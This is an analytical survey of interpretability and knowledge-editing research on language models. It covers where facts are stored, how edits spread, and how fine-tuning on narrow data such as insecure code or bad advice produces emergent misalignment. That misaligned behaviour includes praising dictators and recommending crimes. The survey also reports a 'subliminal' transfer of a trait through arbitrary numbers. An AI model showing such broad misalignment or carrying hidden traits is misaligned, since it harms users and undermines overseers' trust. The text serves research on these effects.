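| False answer beats the true one | 22.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| The same, with the prompt reworded | 24.7% | 87.9% | 96.4% |
| True answer still wins for similar subjects | 78.1% | 40.4% | 75.4% |

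After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. The edit did not affect the model's answer for another physicist, Robert Millikan, whose field it still wrongly gave as astronomy. Edits generalised best at the last token of the subject and around layer 18, close to where tracing had found the strongest effects. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

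### Four neurons per fact

A year earlier, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed a more precise location in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. A neuron here is one key in a feed-forward layer together with its coefficient, and the version of BERT they studied has 36,864 of them. For a fact such as "The capital of Ireland is Dublin", they raised each neuron's coefficient from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and added up how strongly the probability of "Dublin" responded at each step. They kept the neurons that scored highly across most wordings of the fact, an average of 4.13 per fact.

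When Dai and colleagues set the neurons they had identified for a fact to zero, the probability of the right answer fell by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Facts with different relations shared almost none of their neurons. However, the low number of neurons per fact is largely a product of the method, because Dai and colleagues adjusted the cut-off until the average was between two and five. A 29% drop also leaves most of the probability, so the rest of the network must supply much of the answer.

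Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for "these" and "those" and another for "this" and "that". Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely, but it did the same to "scattered", which appears mostly with plural nouns but can also describe a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". The neuron therefore seems to track which words occur together more than a grammatical rule. Suppressing such neurons reversed the model's choice between singular and plural forms in at most 5.2% of cases. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store patterns of word use that people can often interpret, but that these patterns don't amount to knowledge.

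Their results are good evidence that the search finds more than facts, but weaker evidence that these layers contain no facts, because the same matrix can store both grammatical patterns and geographical facts.

### Edits work where tracing finds little

Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts and found that both tracing and editing did best in the middle layers. These averages don't show whether tracing can find the right layer for a particular fact. Hase and colleagues tested this on GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and about 6 billion weights. For each of 652 facts that the model knew, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit there. They measured an edit's success by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible increase.

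The strength of the tracing effect at a layer barely predicted how well edits there worked, although it should if tracing locates a stored fact. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits at layer 6 changed those facts too. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

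Most of that 94.7% probably reflects a failure at the last layer, since average success was above 96% at every other layer tested. When nearly every edit succeeds, there is little variation left for tracing to predict. But tracing also explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in the other tests, which covered reworded prompts, effects on similar subjects, other editing methods, and edits meant to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it.

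Hase and colleagues argue that tracing answers a different question from editing, not that it is wrong. Tracing shows where activations carry the information during a computation, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the outcome. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together add 5 to the score for "Seattle". An edit at layer 6 that adds 8 to the score for "Paris" would override the old association, even if the later layers still supplied "Seattle" as before.

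### Three meanings of "stored in"

To say that a network stores a fact in some part of its weights can mean that recall fails without that part, that changing the part can change the answer, or that the part holds the information, in the sense that it would have turned out differently if the training data had contained a different fact. Even in a very simple network, one of these claims can be true of a part while another is false. Suppose layers 5 and 6 each add 3 to the score for "Paris", and the strongest rival has a score of 2. Layer 7 carries the scores to the position where the answer is due, and layer 8 adds nothing.

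| Part | Recall fails without it | A change there can alter the answer | Holds the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Layer 6 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Layer 7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Layer 8 | No | Yes | No |

Removing either layer 5 or layer 6 leaves "Paris" with a score of 3, which is still high enough for the model to output it. A researcher who switched off one layer at a time would find that only removing layer 7 changes the answer, even though layer 7 contains nothing about France.

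Setting knowledge neurons to zero tests the first claim, and the modest drop suggests that other parts can compensate. ROME tests the second claim, which is true almost everywhere in GPT-J and so is little help in locating a fact. Tracing shows that certain activations hold the information, and the experiment with frozen layers shows that the middle feed-forward layers help produce it. For weights, swapping parts between two copies of a model, as proposed earlier, would be a better test of the third claim than editing, because a transplanted part contains only what ordinary training put there, while an edited value is designed to force a particular answer.

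Evidence from newer models makes it less likely that a fact has a single location. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) applied causal tracing to models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In the Qwen-based models, early attention layers affected the answer more than feed-forward layers did. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) still places factual recall mainly in the feed-forward layers, where a single large weight could connect a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to one for being in San Francisco. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) argues the opposite, as its title states.

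The Qwen result could mean either that attention stores the facts in those models or that it passes on what other layers need. An early attention layer might, for instance, combine the tokens of a name, and so matter for the same reason as layer 7 in the example. Storage is also possible, since Nichani and colleagues constructed attention layers that store facts.

### Facts that should change too

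RippleEdits is a set of tests for how changing one fact affects others. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) explains it with the example of Prince having a different sibling, which would change some other facts but not all of them. *SUIT* (2025) reports results on these tests for 100 single edits about well-known subjects. It compares its own method, also called SUIT, with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each change over several layers, and AlphaEdit, which restricts edits to directions that should leave other facts unchanged.

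| What the question tests | Example | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another name for the subject | Sibling of Prince Roger Nelson | 0.131 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| A fact about the new answer | Profession of Prince's sibling | 0.256 | 0.482 | 0.497 |
| An indirect description of the subject | Sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Other facts about the subject, which should stay the same | Prince's mother | 0.220 | 0.597 | 0.500 |

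One would expect these zeros from a lookup. The edit responds to the key for "Prince", and a question about the founder of Paisley Park Records may never produce that key at the edited layer. *PropMEND* (2025) notes that models can answer some RippleEdits questions by copying the edited fact. This makes the perfect scores in the first row less impressive, but copying would also have given the right answer in the third row, yet every method failed there.

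Niu and colleagues found similar gaps with ROME in GPT-2 XL. After they changed the capital of Canada from Ottawa to Rome, the model still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada" and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for tooth pain. The first failure is another case of the reversal curse, and Meng and colleagues had already said that changing both directions takes two edits. The toothache example is more damaging, because keys with similar meanings should overlap enough for the edit to affect both phrasings.

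*Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that in the original RippleEdits study, methods that change weights scored below 50% on questions about what follows from the new fact. Methods that put the new fact in the prompt did better. So a model may be able to work out what follows from a fact in its prompt, but not do so for a fact edited into its weights.

One remedy is to edit the implied facts as well. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gave several editing methods the other changed facts along each chain of reasoning. On 200 questions that required two to four steps, its own method beat the strongest competitor by 6.3% on two-step chains and 15.8% on four-step chains. Somebody has to list the implied facts first, though, and there can be many. For the fact that Harry Potter's school is Hogwarts,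 *ThinkEval* (2025) built 100 chains of related facts leading from Harry Potter to Hogwarts. It counts an edit as incomplete if a series of questions along one of these chains can still recover the old fact.

### When an edit distorts a ring

Edits can also change too much. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied this in a two-layer transformer trained on facts about 2,048 invented entities. They arranged the entities in three rings with unrelated orders. For each ring, eight relations specified which entity was one, two, three or four places away in either direction. The training text consisted of random routes through these facts, written as alternating entities and relations.

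Before any edits, the network recalled 94% to 99% of the facts, depending on the ring. It also correctly answered 79% to 94% of questions that required new combinations of two relations. Neighbours on a ring were also neighbours in the network's activation space. Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to replace correct answers with wrong ones one to four places further along the ring.

They measured the distortion by comparing the distances between all pairs of entities before and after the edit:

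$$R = \frac{\|D_* - D_0\|}{\|D_0\|}.$$

$D_0$ is the table of distances before the edit and $D_*$ is the table after it. The double bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose A, B and C lie on a line, with B between A and C and 1 unit from each. If an edit moves C one unit further out, the distances change from 1, 1 and 2 to 1, 2 and 3, and R is 0.58. Rotating the whole arrangement doesn't affect R, but rescaling it does. If every distance doubled, R would be 1 even though the shape was the same.

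| Places between old and new answer | ROME: R | ROME: change in recall (points) | MEMIT: R | MEMIT: change in recall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | −1.5 | 1.89 | −1.6 |
| 2 | 21.93 | −67.0 | 8.58 | −58.0 |
| 3 | 26.22 | −77.1 | 9.32 | −67.0 |
| 4 | 27.90 | −77.9 | 8.78 | −68.7 |

Nishi and colleagues give R without a unit. If it is a ratio, 27.90 would mean that the distances had grown at least 26-fold overall, while if it is a percentage, they would have changed by 28%. Either way, moving an answer by one place did little harm, and moving it by two wrecked the network's recall. Nishi and colleagues say the distortion increased with distance for every editing method they tried. The results for ROME fit that description, but for MEMIT and a third method, PMET, nearly all of the increase comes between one place and two.

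They call the effect representation shattering and propose that it explains why edited models lose other abilities. In a separate experiment correcting facts the network had learned wrongly, distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy. They regard their results as strong evidence of a causal link but don't claim proof.

Another possible explanation comes from ROME's formula, in which the change to the matrix is proportional to $v_* - Wk_*$, the difference between the new output and the old one. If distant entities on a ring have very different values, a longer move requires a larger change, which also alters the outputs for every other key that overlaps with the edited one. Overlap must be severe in this network, which uses activations of only 24 numbers for more than 49,000 single-step facts. Interference could then cause both the distorted ring and the lost facts,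 without either causing the other.

Two results fit this explanation better than the idea that a ring breaks when it has to accommodate a false fact. ROME edits to one ring damaged recall on the other rings almost equally, although the new fact did not contradict anything there. Corrections also did harm, although they brought the network's answers closer to the true ring. On an unrelated ring, a correction caused a drop of 22 points with ROME, 7 with MEMIT and 2 with PMET, so the editing method accounts for much of the damage. Comparing short and long moves that change the weights by the same amount could help tell the explanations apart.

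Nishi and colleagues also tested the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, whose activations for the months form a ring. They used MEMIT to change the answers to prompts such as "January is followed eight months later by the month of", moving each answer one, two or three months earlier. The further they moved the answers, the more distorted the ring looked in their plots and the lower the model scored on a general reasoning benchmark. They found similar effects in Mamba. Each test applied 36 false statements about the twelve months, because earlier studies had found that large models were damaged most consistently after many edits. The results are therefore evidence about the effect of a series of edits that contradict closely connected facts, and weaker evidence about the effect of changing a single fact.

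For one arbitrary fact in a large model, replacing a record fairly describes what ROME achieves. In GPT-2 XL, the true answer's success rate for similar subjects fell by less than three points. The failure to update implied facts also fits, since replacing one card in a filing cabinet doesn't rewrite the others. But the filing cabinet doesn't explain why edits to one ring damaged the others, because a new card can't damage cards in another drawer. A matrix with overlapping keys has no separate drawers, so how much an edit affects other facts depends on how crowded the memory is and how large a change the new answer requires.

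## Does training on one thing change what lies near it?

Ordinary training, like an edit, changes weights that many inputs share, so learning one thing can alter a network's answers about others. For a single small training step, a short formula gives the size of this side effect. Let $L_A$ be the loss on a training example A, and $s_B$ the score that the network gives to some answer on a different prompt B. The gradient, written ∇, lists how strongly a quantity responds to each weight. A training step of size η changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla L_A$, and therefore changes the score by about

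$$\Delta s_B \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_A \cdot \nabla s_B.$$

Training a network on question A also changes its answer to question B if both answers depend on the same weights in similar ways, but not if the gradients of the two answers are perpendicular.

In the matrix memory described earlier, this dot product reduces to the overlap between keys. In a deep network the gradients can have billions of entries, and the formula does not require inputs with similar meanings or activations to have similar gradients. Spatial accounts add the claim that such inputs do have similar gradients, and so predict that training on one item mainly shifts its neighbours on the map. Some of the evidence comes from teaching a model a single odd fact, and some from fine-tuning it on a narrow set of bad answers.

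### Vermilion sand

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) taught language models one text at a time in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. One text makes strange claims about hurricanes and ends by associating joy with the colour vermilion. A model trained on this text completed "The color of polluted water is" with "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". It also gave vermilion as a colour of sand and of human skin.

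The full set, called Outlandish, has 1,320 texts, which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model generated. Each text leads up to one of 12 keywords, three from each of four themes: colours, places, jobs and foods. The 110 texts for a keyword range from plain truths through exaggerations and falsehoods to words in random order. In a separate run for each text, the researchers put it into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of eight training examples, alongside ordinary material. They then gave the model unrelated prompts on the same theme and calculated a priming score:

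$$S = \text{average over prompts of } \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{prompt})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{prompt})}.$$

If training raises the probability of "vermilion" from 0.0001 to 0.01 after one prompt and from 0.001 to 0.002 after another, the ratios are 100 and 2, and the score is 51.

Priming was strong within a theme and much weaker across themes. A model that had learned to link joy with vermilion was far less likely to mention vermilion when prompted about countries or jobs, although some effect remained. This pattern is consistent with learning that spreads to nearby contexts. The sentence about joy and the prompt about sand both need a colour word, so the model's activations just before that word are probably similar, and the changed weights affect both.

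However, a lookup with overlapping keys would produce the same limit, so the result supports the idea that prompts have neighbourhoods but doesn't favour a map over a memory. It also doesn't show whether training affects the neighbours of the word itself. If training moved a region of the map, "scarlet" should become more likely along with "vermilion", but the priming score measures only the keyword. Sun and colleagues suggest extending the score to synonyms and related terms.

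The strength of priming depends on how unexpected the keyword is in the training text. Sun and colleagues compared eight measurements taken before training, including the length of the text and the model's overall loss on it. The best predictor was the probability that the model gave the keyword at its place in the text. Priming occurred when this probability was below about 0.001, and there was very little above that. The pattern appeared in Google's PaLM 2 and Gemma and in Meta's Llama. It also held among texts for a single keyword, which share the same test prompts and therefore the same starting probabilities, so the pattern does not come from dividing by those probabilities to calculate the priming score. The keyword's probability contains no information about how close the test prompts are to the training text.

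Surprising texts might cause more priming because they require a larger change. To raise a keyword's probability to 0.9, training has to increase the logarithm of its odds by 4.4 if the probability starts at 0.1, and by 13.7 if it starts at 0.00001. Sun and colleagues checked whether priming rose together with memorisation of the text during the first five training steps. It did in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and they say they still don't understand the mechanism.

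They have better evidence that surprise matters at all. For each keyword, they took the four texts that caused the most priming and added sentences that led up to the odd claim through intermediate ideas, which made the keyword less surprising. Priming fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the other two models, and the models still learned the original text. In PaLM 2, this worked better than paraphrasing the text or adding its logical consequences, so the reduction did not come merely from training on more sentences.

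In another experiment, the researchers discarded the largest 8% of the weight changes and kept the rest. In PaLM 2, this cut priming by a median of 96% and left memorisation largely intact. Memorisation and priming therefore seem to depend partly on different weight changes, which suggests that learning a fact does not necessarily affect its neighbours.

Surprise may not be sufficient for priming either. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-weight PaLM model on paragraphs with false claims, such as one saying that mammals appeared 79 million years ago. The model then used 79 for the running speed of mammals and for their DNA content. Scrambled versions of the paragraphs caused much less priming, though the keywords should have been surprising there too. Perhaps a text has to make enough sense for the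 model to link the keyword to a kind of question, but this is a conjecture because the dataset had only five false paragraphs.

### Insecure code and its control

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered a case in which fine-tuning changed a model's answers on topics that seem unrelated to the training data. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answers a programming request with code that contains security flaws. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, recounts that such a model praises dictators and recommends crimes when asked about things other than code. Broadly harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on narrow data is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found it in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and in 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance.

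"Emergent Misalignment" also reports a control that used the same vulnerable code, but in which the requests presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone can't explain why misalignment spreads. A spatial account fits this result only if the request changes where the code lies. That is possible, because the activations at each piece of code depend on the words before it.

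The control does not work equally well in every experiment. Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on insecure code and on the educational version, and had another language model judge the answers. Between 1.8% and 5.2% were misaligned after training on insecure code, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on the educational version, if anything the reverse of the expected order. Misalignment was weak in these runs, which makes a difference hard to detect. Training on data other than code can also cause misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it in GPT-4o with wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance, mathematics and other subjects. Answers with subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

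### Spillover between overlapping features

The most explicitly spatial explanation comes from Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*. It relies on superposition, the overlap between the directions of different features. Suppose fine-tuning on insecure code pushes an activation h by an amount α along the direction of an insecure-code feature:

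$$\Delta h = \alpha\, d_{\text{insecure}}.$$

The strength of any other feature j is roughly the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction $d_j$, so it changes by

$$\Delta f_j = d_j \cdot \Delta h = \alpha\, (d_j \cdot d_{\text{insecure}}).$$

If the directions have length 1, a feature with a cosine of 0.2 to the trained one gets a fifth of the push, and a perpendicular feature gets none. If a feature for toxic language overlaps with the one for insecure code, training on insecure code also strengthens it, even though no training example rewards toxic language. Minegishi and colleagues suggest the two could overlap because people often discuss careless code in heated language on informal forums.

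The derivation assumes that fine-tuning moves activations along the insecure-code feature. But training adjusts weights to make the insecure code more likely, which may also shift activations in other directions. The derivation also leaves out the step in which a sparse autoencoder sets weak readings to zero. Under the rule used earlier for six features in the plane (double the dot product, subtract 1, drop negatives), a push of 1 along one feature would have no effect on another feature whose direction has a cosine of 0.2 with the first. Spillover could therefore occur only when the push is large.

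Minegishi and colleagues measured the overlaps with sparse autoencoders. They selected the 100 features that correlated best with insecure rather than secure code and the 100 that correlated best with toxic rather than harmless text, then averaged the highest cosine similarities between the two groups. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, the average was 0.209 for insecure code and 0.047 for secure code. It was 0.254 to 0.280 for wrong advice on health, careers and law, and about 0.05 for correct advice.

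The lower figures are about what chance would produce. Among 100 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the one closest to a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.05 with it. So the features for insecure code are clearly closer to toxic ones than random directions are, while the features for secure code are no closer.

But an average of maxima doesn't show whether the whole group is closer. If 17 of the 100 insecure-code features were also on the toxic list, and the other 83 were at the level of secure code, the average would still be 0.209. What the features represent is also uncertain. Automatic descriptions of eight of them mention file paths, user permissions, web technology and scientific measurements, but not security flaws.

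The same comparison in five models provides a rough test of the account. The last two columns count misaligned answers after fine-tuning. None of the models gave misaligned answers before fine-tuning.

| Model | Cosine to toxic features, insecure code | Cosine to toxic features, secure code | Misaligned answers, insecure code | Misaligned answers, secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.209 | 0.047 | 97 | 56 |
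| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.173 | 0.044 | 63 | 16 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.139 | 0.051 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.303 | 0.045 | 35 | 11 |
| gpt-oss, 20B | 0.168 | 0.076 | 81 | 11 |

Within the Gemma family, misalignment falls as the cosine falls, as the account predicts, but the other two models don't fit. Llama has the highest cosine, 0.303, but gave fewer than half as many misaligned answers as OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose cosine is 0.168. Across all five models, the correlation between the cosine for insecure code and the number of misaligned answers is only 0.03. Cosines from different models may not be comparable, because the models have different autoencoders and fine-tuning may push their activations by different amounts. That would weaken this evidence against the account, but it would also weaken the trend among the three Gemma models, which differ in the same ways.

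Fine-tuning the smallest Gemma model on secure code led to 56 misaligned answers, more than half as many as insecure code did, although the features of secure code were no closer to toxic ones than chance would predict. Fine-tuning must therefore have some other effect as well. It may weaken the model's earlier safety training. According to studies cited in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026), fine-tuning on almost any dataset does this.

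Minegishi and colleagues also used the overlaps to clean a mixture of secure and insecure code. They removed the half of the examples closest to the toxic features and fine-tuned the smallest Gemma model on the rest. The number of misaligned answers fell 34.5%, from 87 to 57. Removing a random half left 84, and removing examples that another language model judged harmful left 59.

The model learned insecure code about equally well after the geometric filter and after random removal. Its perplexity on such code, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, was 1.760 and 1.766 respectively. This counts against the idea that the geometric filter worked just by removing more of the insecure code. Perplexity rose to 1.820 when the other language model selected the examples to remove. The geometry is therefore useful for picking out harmful examples, but the similar results of the two filters,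 57 and 59, are weak evidence that overlap causes the harm. Minegishi and colleagues say their evidence is mainly correlational, since they have not moved features closer together or further apart to see whether misalignment changes.

Nadaf's measurements come closer to the formula for a single training step. He calculated the first step of fine-tuning on several datasets and compared its direction with the gradient of a preference for misaligned answers. The cosine was 0.0192 for insecure code, 0.0233 for harmless chat and 0.000003 for a random direction. Almost any real text therefore pushed the model slightly towards misaligned answers, and the bad data did not have the largest effect. When the code was the same and only the framing differed, the insecure version pushed harder than the educational one in 69% of prompt groups, by about 7% of the effect they shared.

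These comparisons concern features or gradients. There is more evidence for a neighbourhood of prompts, like the one around vermilion. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models on insecure code and bad advice and recorded activations at the end of each prompt, before the model began to answer. The more the activations of the training and test prompts overlapped before fine-tuning, the more similarly fine-tuning shifted them. When the researchers replaced the directions of the training prompts with random ones, the overlap explained almost nothing about the shifts. A spatial account predicts this pattern, but similar shifts in activations don't by themselves establish that nearby prompts receive more harmful answers.

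### One character behind many answers

Under the spillover account, toxic features grow as a by-product, whether or not they help the model predict the training data. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI propose instead that these features grow because they improve the model's predictions. A language model learns to imitate many kinds of people, including malicious ones, as it learns to predict text. A malicious character makes insecure code more likely, so strengthening that character lowers the loss on insecure code. The character also has opinions about dictators and crime, so the model's answers on those subjects change too.

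Wang and colleagues looked for such a character by training a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o. They compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning on bad answers, took the 1,000 that had increased the most, and added each one's direction to the original model's activations to see which caused misalignment. The feature with the strongest effect, which they call the toxic persona, responds in ordinary text mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other features on the final list of ten concern sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice.

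The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared when a quarter of the health advice was wrong or three-quarters of the code was insecure. A model misaligned by training on insecure code became almost fully aligned again after about 120 examples of secure code, and a similar amount of correct health advice worked nearly as well. This is easier to explain if training changed a character that affects answers on every subject than if it caused damage only around insecure code.

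The two accounts are compatible to some extent. Wang and colleagues report that the directions of their ten features overlap more than random directions do, so pushing one feature should also move the others, as the spillover formula predicts. But the persona account better explains the educational control. If the request is for a security course, a helpful teacher would also write the vulnerable code, so the model can fit the data without imitating someone malicious.

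This kind of spread can also occur without harmful data. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics with factually defensible, right-leaning answers in dry academic prose. The model's answers on criminal justice and the environment also moved to the right, while training on left-leaning answers to the same questions moved them to the left. Its answers about food and holidays shifted somewhat too, but its answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. Training on conservative-sounding answers about country music had a larger effect on extreme political views, raising the model's score for extreme right-wing content from 0.09 to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1.

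A spatial account can describe this pattern only if nearness depends on which opinions the same people tend to hold. Country music is no closer to politics in subject matter than jigsaw puzzles are. Graham and colleagues also put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt, without changing any weights. The model's opinions shifted in the same direction but by a smaller amount, which suggests that it had already linked these opinions before fine-tuning.

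### Removing the character

Nadaf's main experiment tests whether a structure that exists before fine-tuning causes emergent misalignment. He ran the Qwen model on the same answers twice, first with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless, then with one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference between the activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. He reduced these differences to four main directions for each of four domains. The four sets of directions had an average overlap of 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random sets.

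He then fine-tuned the model on bad data while removing the part of each activation that lay in this persona subspace. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left them at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the activations of the original model, which had not been trained on bad data, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

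This is causal evidence of the kind the spillover account lacks. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, with its adherence to the trained behaviour falling from 0.902 to zero on a scale from 0 to 1. We would expect this if the character helps the model learn the bad advice, but also if the procedure made the model unable to play any bad character, or made all its answers more agreeable to the judge. Nadaf points out that the same alignment scores determine both results, so the drop in adherence is not independent evidence.

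Timing also mattered, since removing the subspace after fine-tuning, while the model generated its answers, eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. The subspace seems necessary for the behaviour to form, at least in this one model, but some of the behaviour persists without it. In another arm of the experiment, blocking weight changes along the same directions left misalignment at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the block. Fine-tuning can evidently bring out the character without changing the weights along its directions.

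### When the characters lose their differences

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) argue that fine-tuning makes a model worse at telling characters apart, as well as making it adopt a darker one. If it only adopted a darker character, its other characters should remain distinct. They asked four models to answer a 30-question survey of moral values as 100 different people. For each person, the models answered every question ten times on a scale from 0 to 5.

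GPT-4o chose either end of the scale in 19% of answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code, and 73% after training on insecure code. The researchers' measure of how consistently a model repeats an answer in the same role also fell, on average by 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code, so much of the instability came from fine-tuning in general. Scores on a broad knowledge test hardly changed, so the models had not simply become less capable.

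To look for a corresponding change in the activations, Costa and Vicente gave the 235-billion-weight Qwen3 model descriptions of 1,000 people and recorded one activation per person at each layer. They summarised how many directions the differences between people occupy with the participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. If four directions have equal variance, the ratio is 4. If the variances are 7, 1, 1 and 1, it is 1.9.

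Moving every person by the same amount in a malicious direction would leave this ratio unchanged. At the last layer, training on insecure code lowered it by 10.5%, about 7 percentage points more than training on secure code did. Averaged over all 94 layers, the gap was only half a percentage point. The researchers also trained only one model per condition, so another training run might give a different result. If the difference is real, fine-tuning changes the arrangement as well as the model's place in it.

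The questionnaire also provides some evidence that training on insecure code does not simply switch a model to a villainous character. The original models rated care and fairness lower when Costa and Vicente asked them to play toxic characters. After training on insecure code, most models that were given no role rated nearly everything highly, including care and fairness. A model might praise fairness in a questionnaire and still give malicious advice, so these ratings are better evidence of how it represents characters than of how it will behave.

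### A liking for owls, carried by numbers

In the cases above, one can still find a plausible link in meaning, such as a malicious author who would also write insecure code. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a transfer without such a link and called it subliminal learning. In the experiment, as Minegishi and colleagues describe it, a teacher model instructed to prefer owls generated arbitrary numbers. A student model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the data contained no mention of them.

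Minegishi and colleagues suggest that the numbers might lie near owl-related features in the model's activation space. This would extend the spillover account to the new case, but they offer no measurement to support it. If arbitrary numbers can be neighbours of owls, the account also rules out very little, unless someone can identify the neighbours before seeing the result.

A small example shows how a trait could pass through numbers without any such link. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. Its output when prompted for a number is a + b, and a alone determines the strength of its preference for owls. The teacher has a = 1 and b = 0, so it prefers owls and outputs 1. The student, with both weights still at 0, is trained to output the teacher's number. Both weights contribute equally to the output, so gradient descent raises them equally until each is 0.5.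 The student now has half the teacher's preference for owls.

The formula for a training step explains this transfer. The gradient of the number is (1, 1) and the gradient of the liking is (1, 0), and their dot product is 1. The two are close in the sense that matters for training, because they share a weight, but numbers and owls need not be close in meaning or in activation space. (Cloud's teacher received an instruction instead of different weights, so the example applies to it only if some small change to the weights would have had the same effect as the instruction.)

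The two explanations differ on which students should acquire the teacher's preference for owls. If the preference transfers because ordinary text places certain numbers near owls, any student trained on similar text should acquire it. If it transfers through shared weights, the student should need nearly the same starting weights as the teacher. A student whose preference for owls depends on a third weight, c, would learn the same numbers perfectly without acquiring the preference.

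## Does a model contain its training texts?

Training on a text can change a model's answers on subjects the text never mentions. Whether the model can also repeat the text is a separate question, and popular descriptions of language models differ on it. They compare a model to a library, a database, a compressed file, a store of programs or a map.

Spatial metaphors for memory are much older than language models. In 1980 the psychologist Henry Roediger surveyed the metaphors philosophers and psychologists had used for human memory. Most treated memory as a space with objects in it, and remembering as a search for the right object. Plato compared memory to an aviary, and later writers compared it to a library and a garbage can. In these metaphors, a memory is either in the space or missing from it, and if it is there, it stays unchanged until somebody finds it.

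### From the library to the map

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a compressed file in a 2023 New Yorker essay, calling it a blurry JPEG of the web. JPEG is an image format that saves space by discarding detail. Chiang's main example was a photocopier that compressed a floor plan and then labelled three rooms of different sizes as 14.13 square metres each. The copy was readable, so nobody could tell from it that two of the labels were wrong.

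The AI researcher François Chollet wrote the same year that a language model is more like a store of programs. In the prompt "Rewrite this poem in the style of Shakespeare", the instruction selects a program and the poem is its input.

| Image | What comes back | Typical error | New text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | A whole text or nothing | The wrong book | None |
| Database | An exact record, from any of its fields | An empty result | New combinations of records |
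| Compressed file | An approximation of any text | A plausible detail in place of a lost one | Blends of similar passages |
| Store of programs | A procedure, not a text | The wrong procedure | Old procedures on new material |
| Map | The neighbourhood of a text, not its wording | A near neighbour | Points between known ones |

The library metaphor doesn't explain how models write new texts. A database could find the record linking Tom Cruise and his mother from either name, but GPT-4 found the link from only one. A database would also return nothing if the record were missing, while a model usually gives some answer. The map metaphor better explains errors such as naming Toronto as the capital of Canada, but it doesn't explain how a model can reproduce several hundred words in their original order.

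Chollet's image of a model as a collection of programs explains how a model can rewrite a poem it has never processed. But a program for writing like Shakespeare does not contain the text of *Hamlet*, so the image predicts that a model will not reproduce the play word for word. One could add a program that only prints *Hamlet*, but then the image would be compatible with any result.

Chiang's image is the best guide to a model's errors, because the details a model invents are usually as plausible as the photocopier's incorrect numbers. Chiang also wrote that anyone looking for an exact sequence would only ever get an approximation, and researchers have since tested this claim on whole books.

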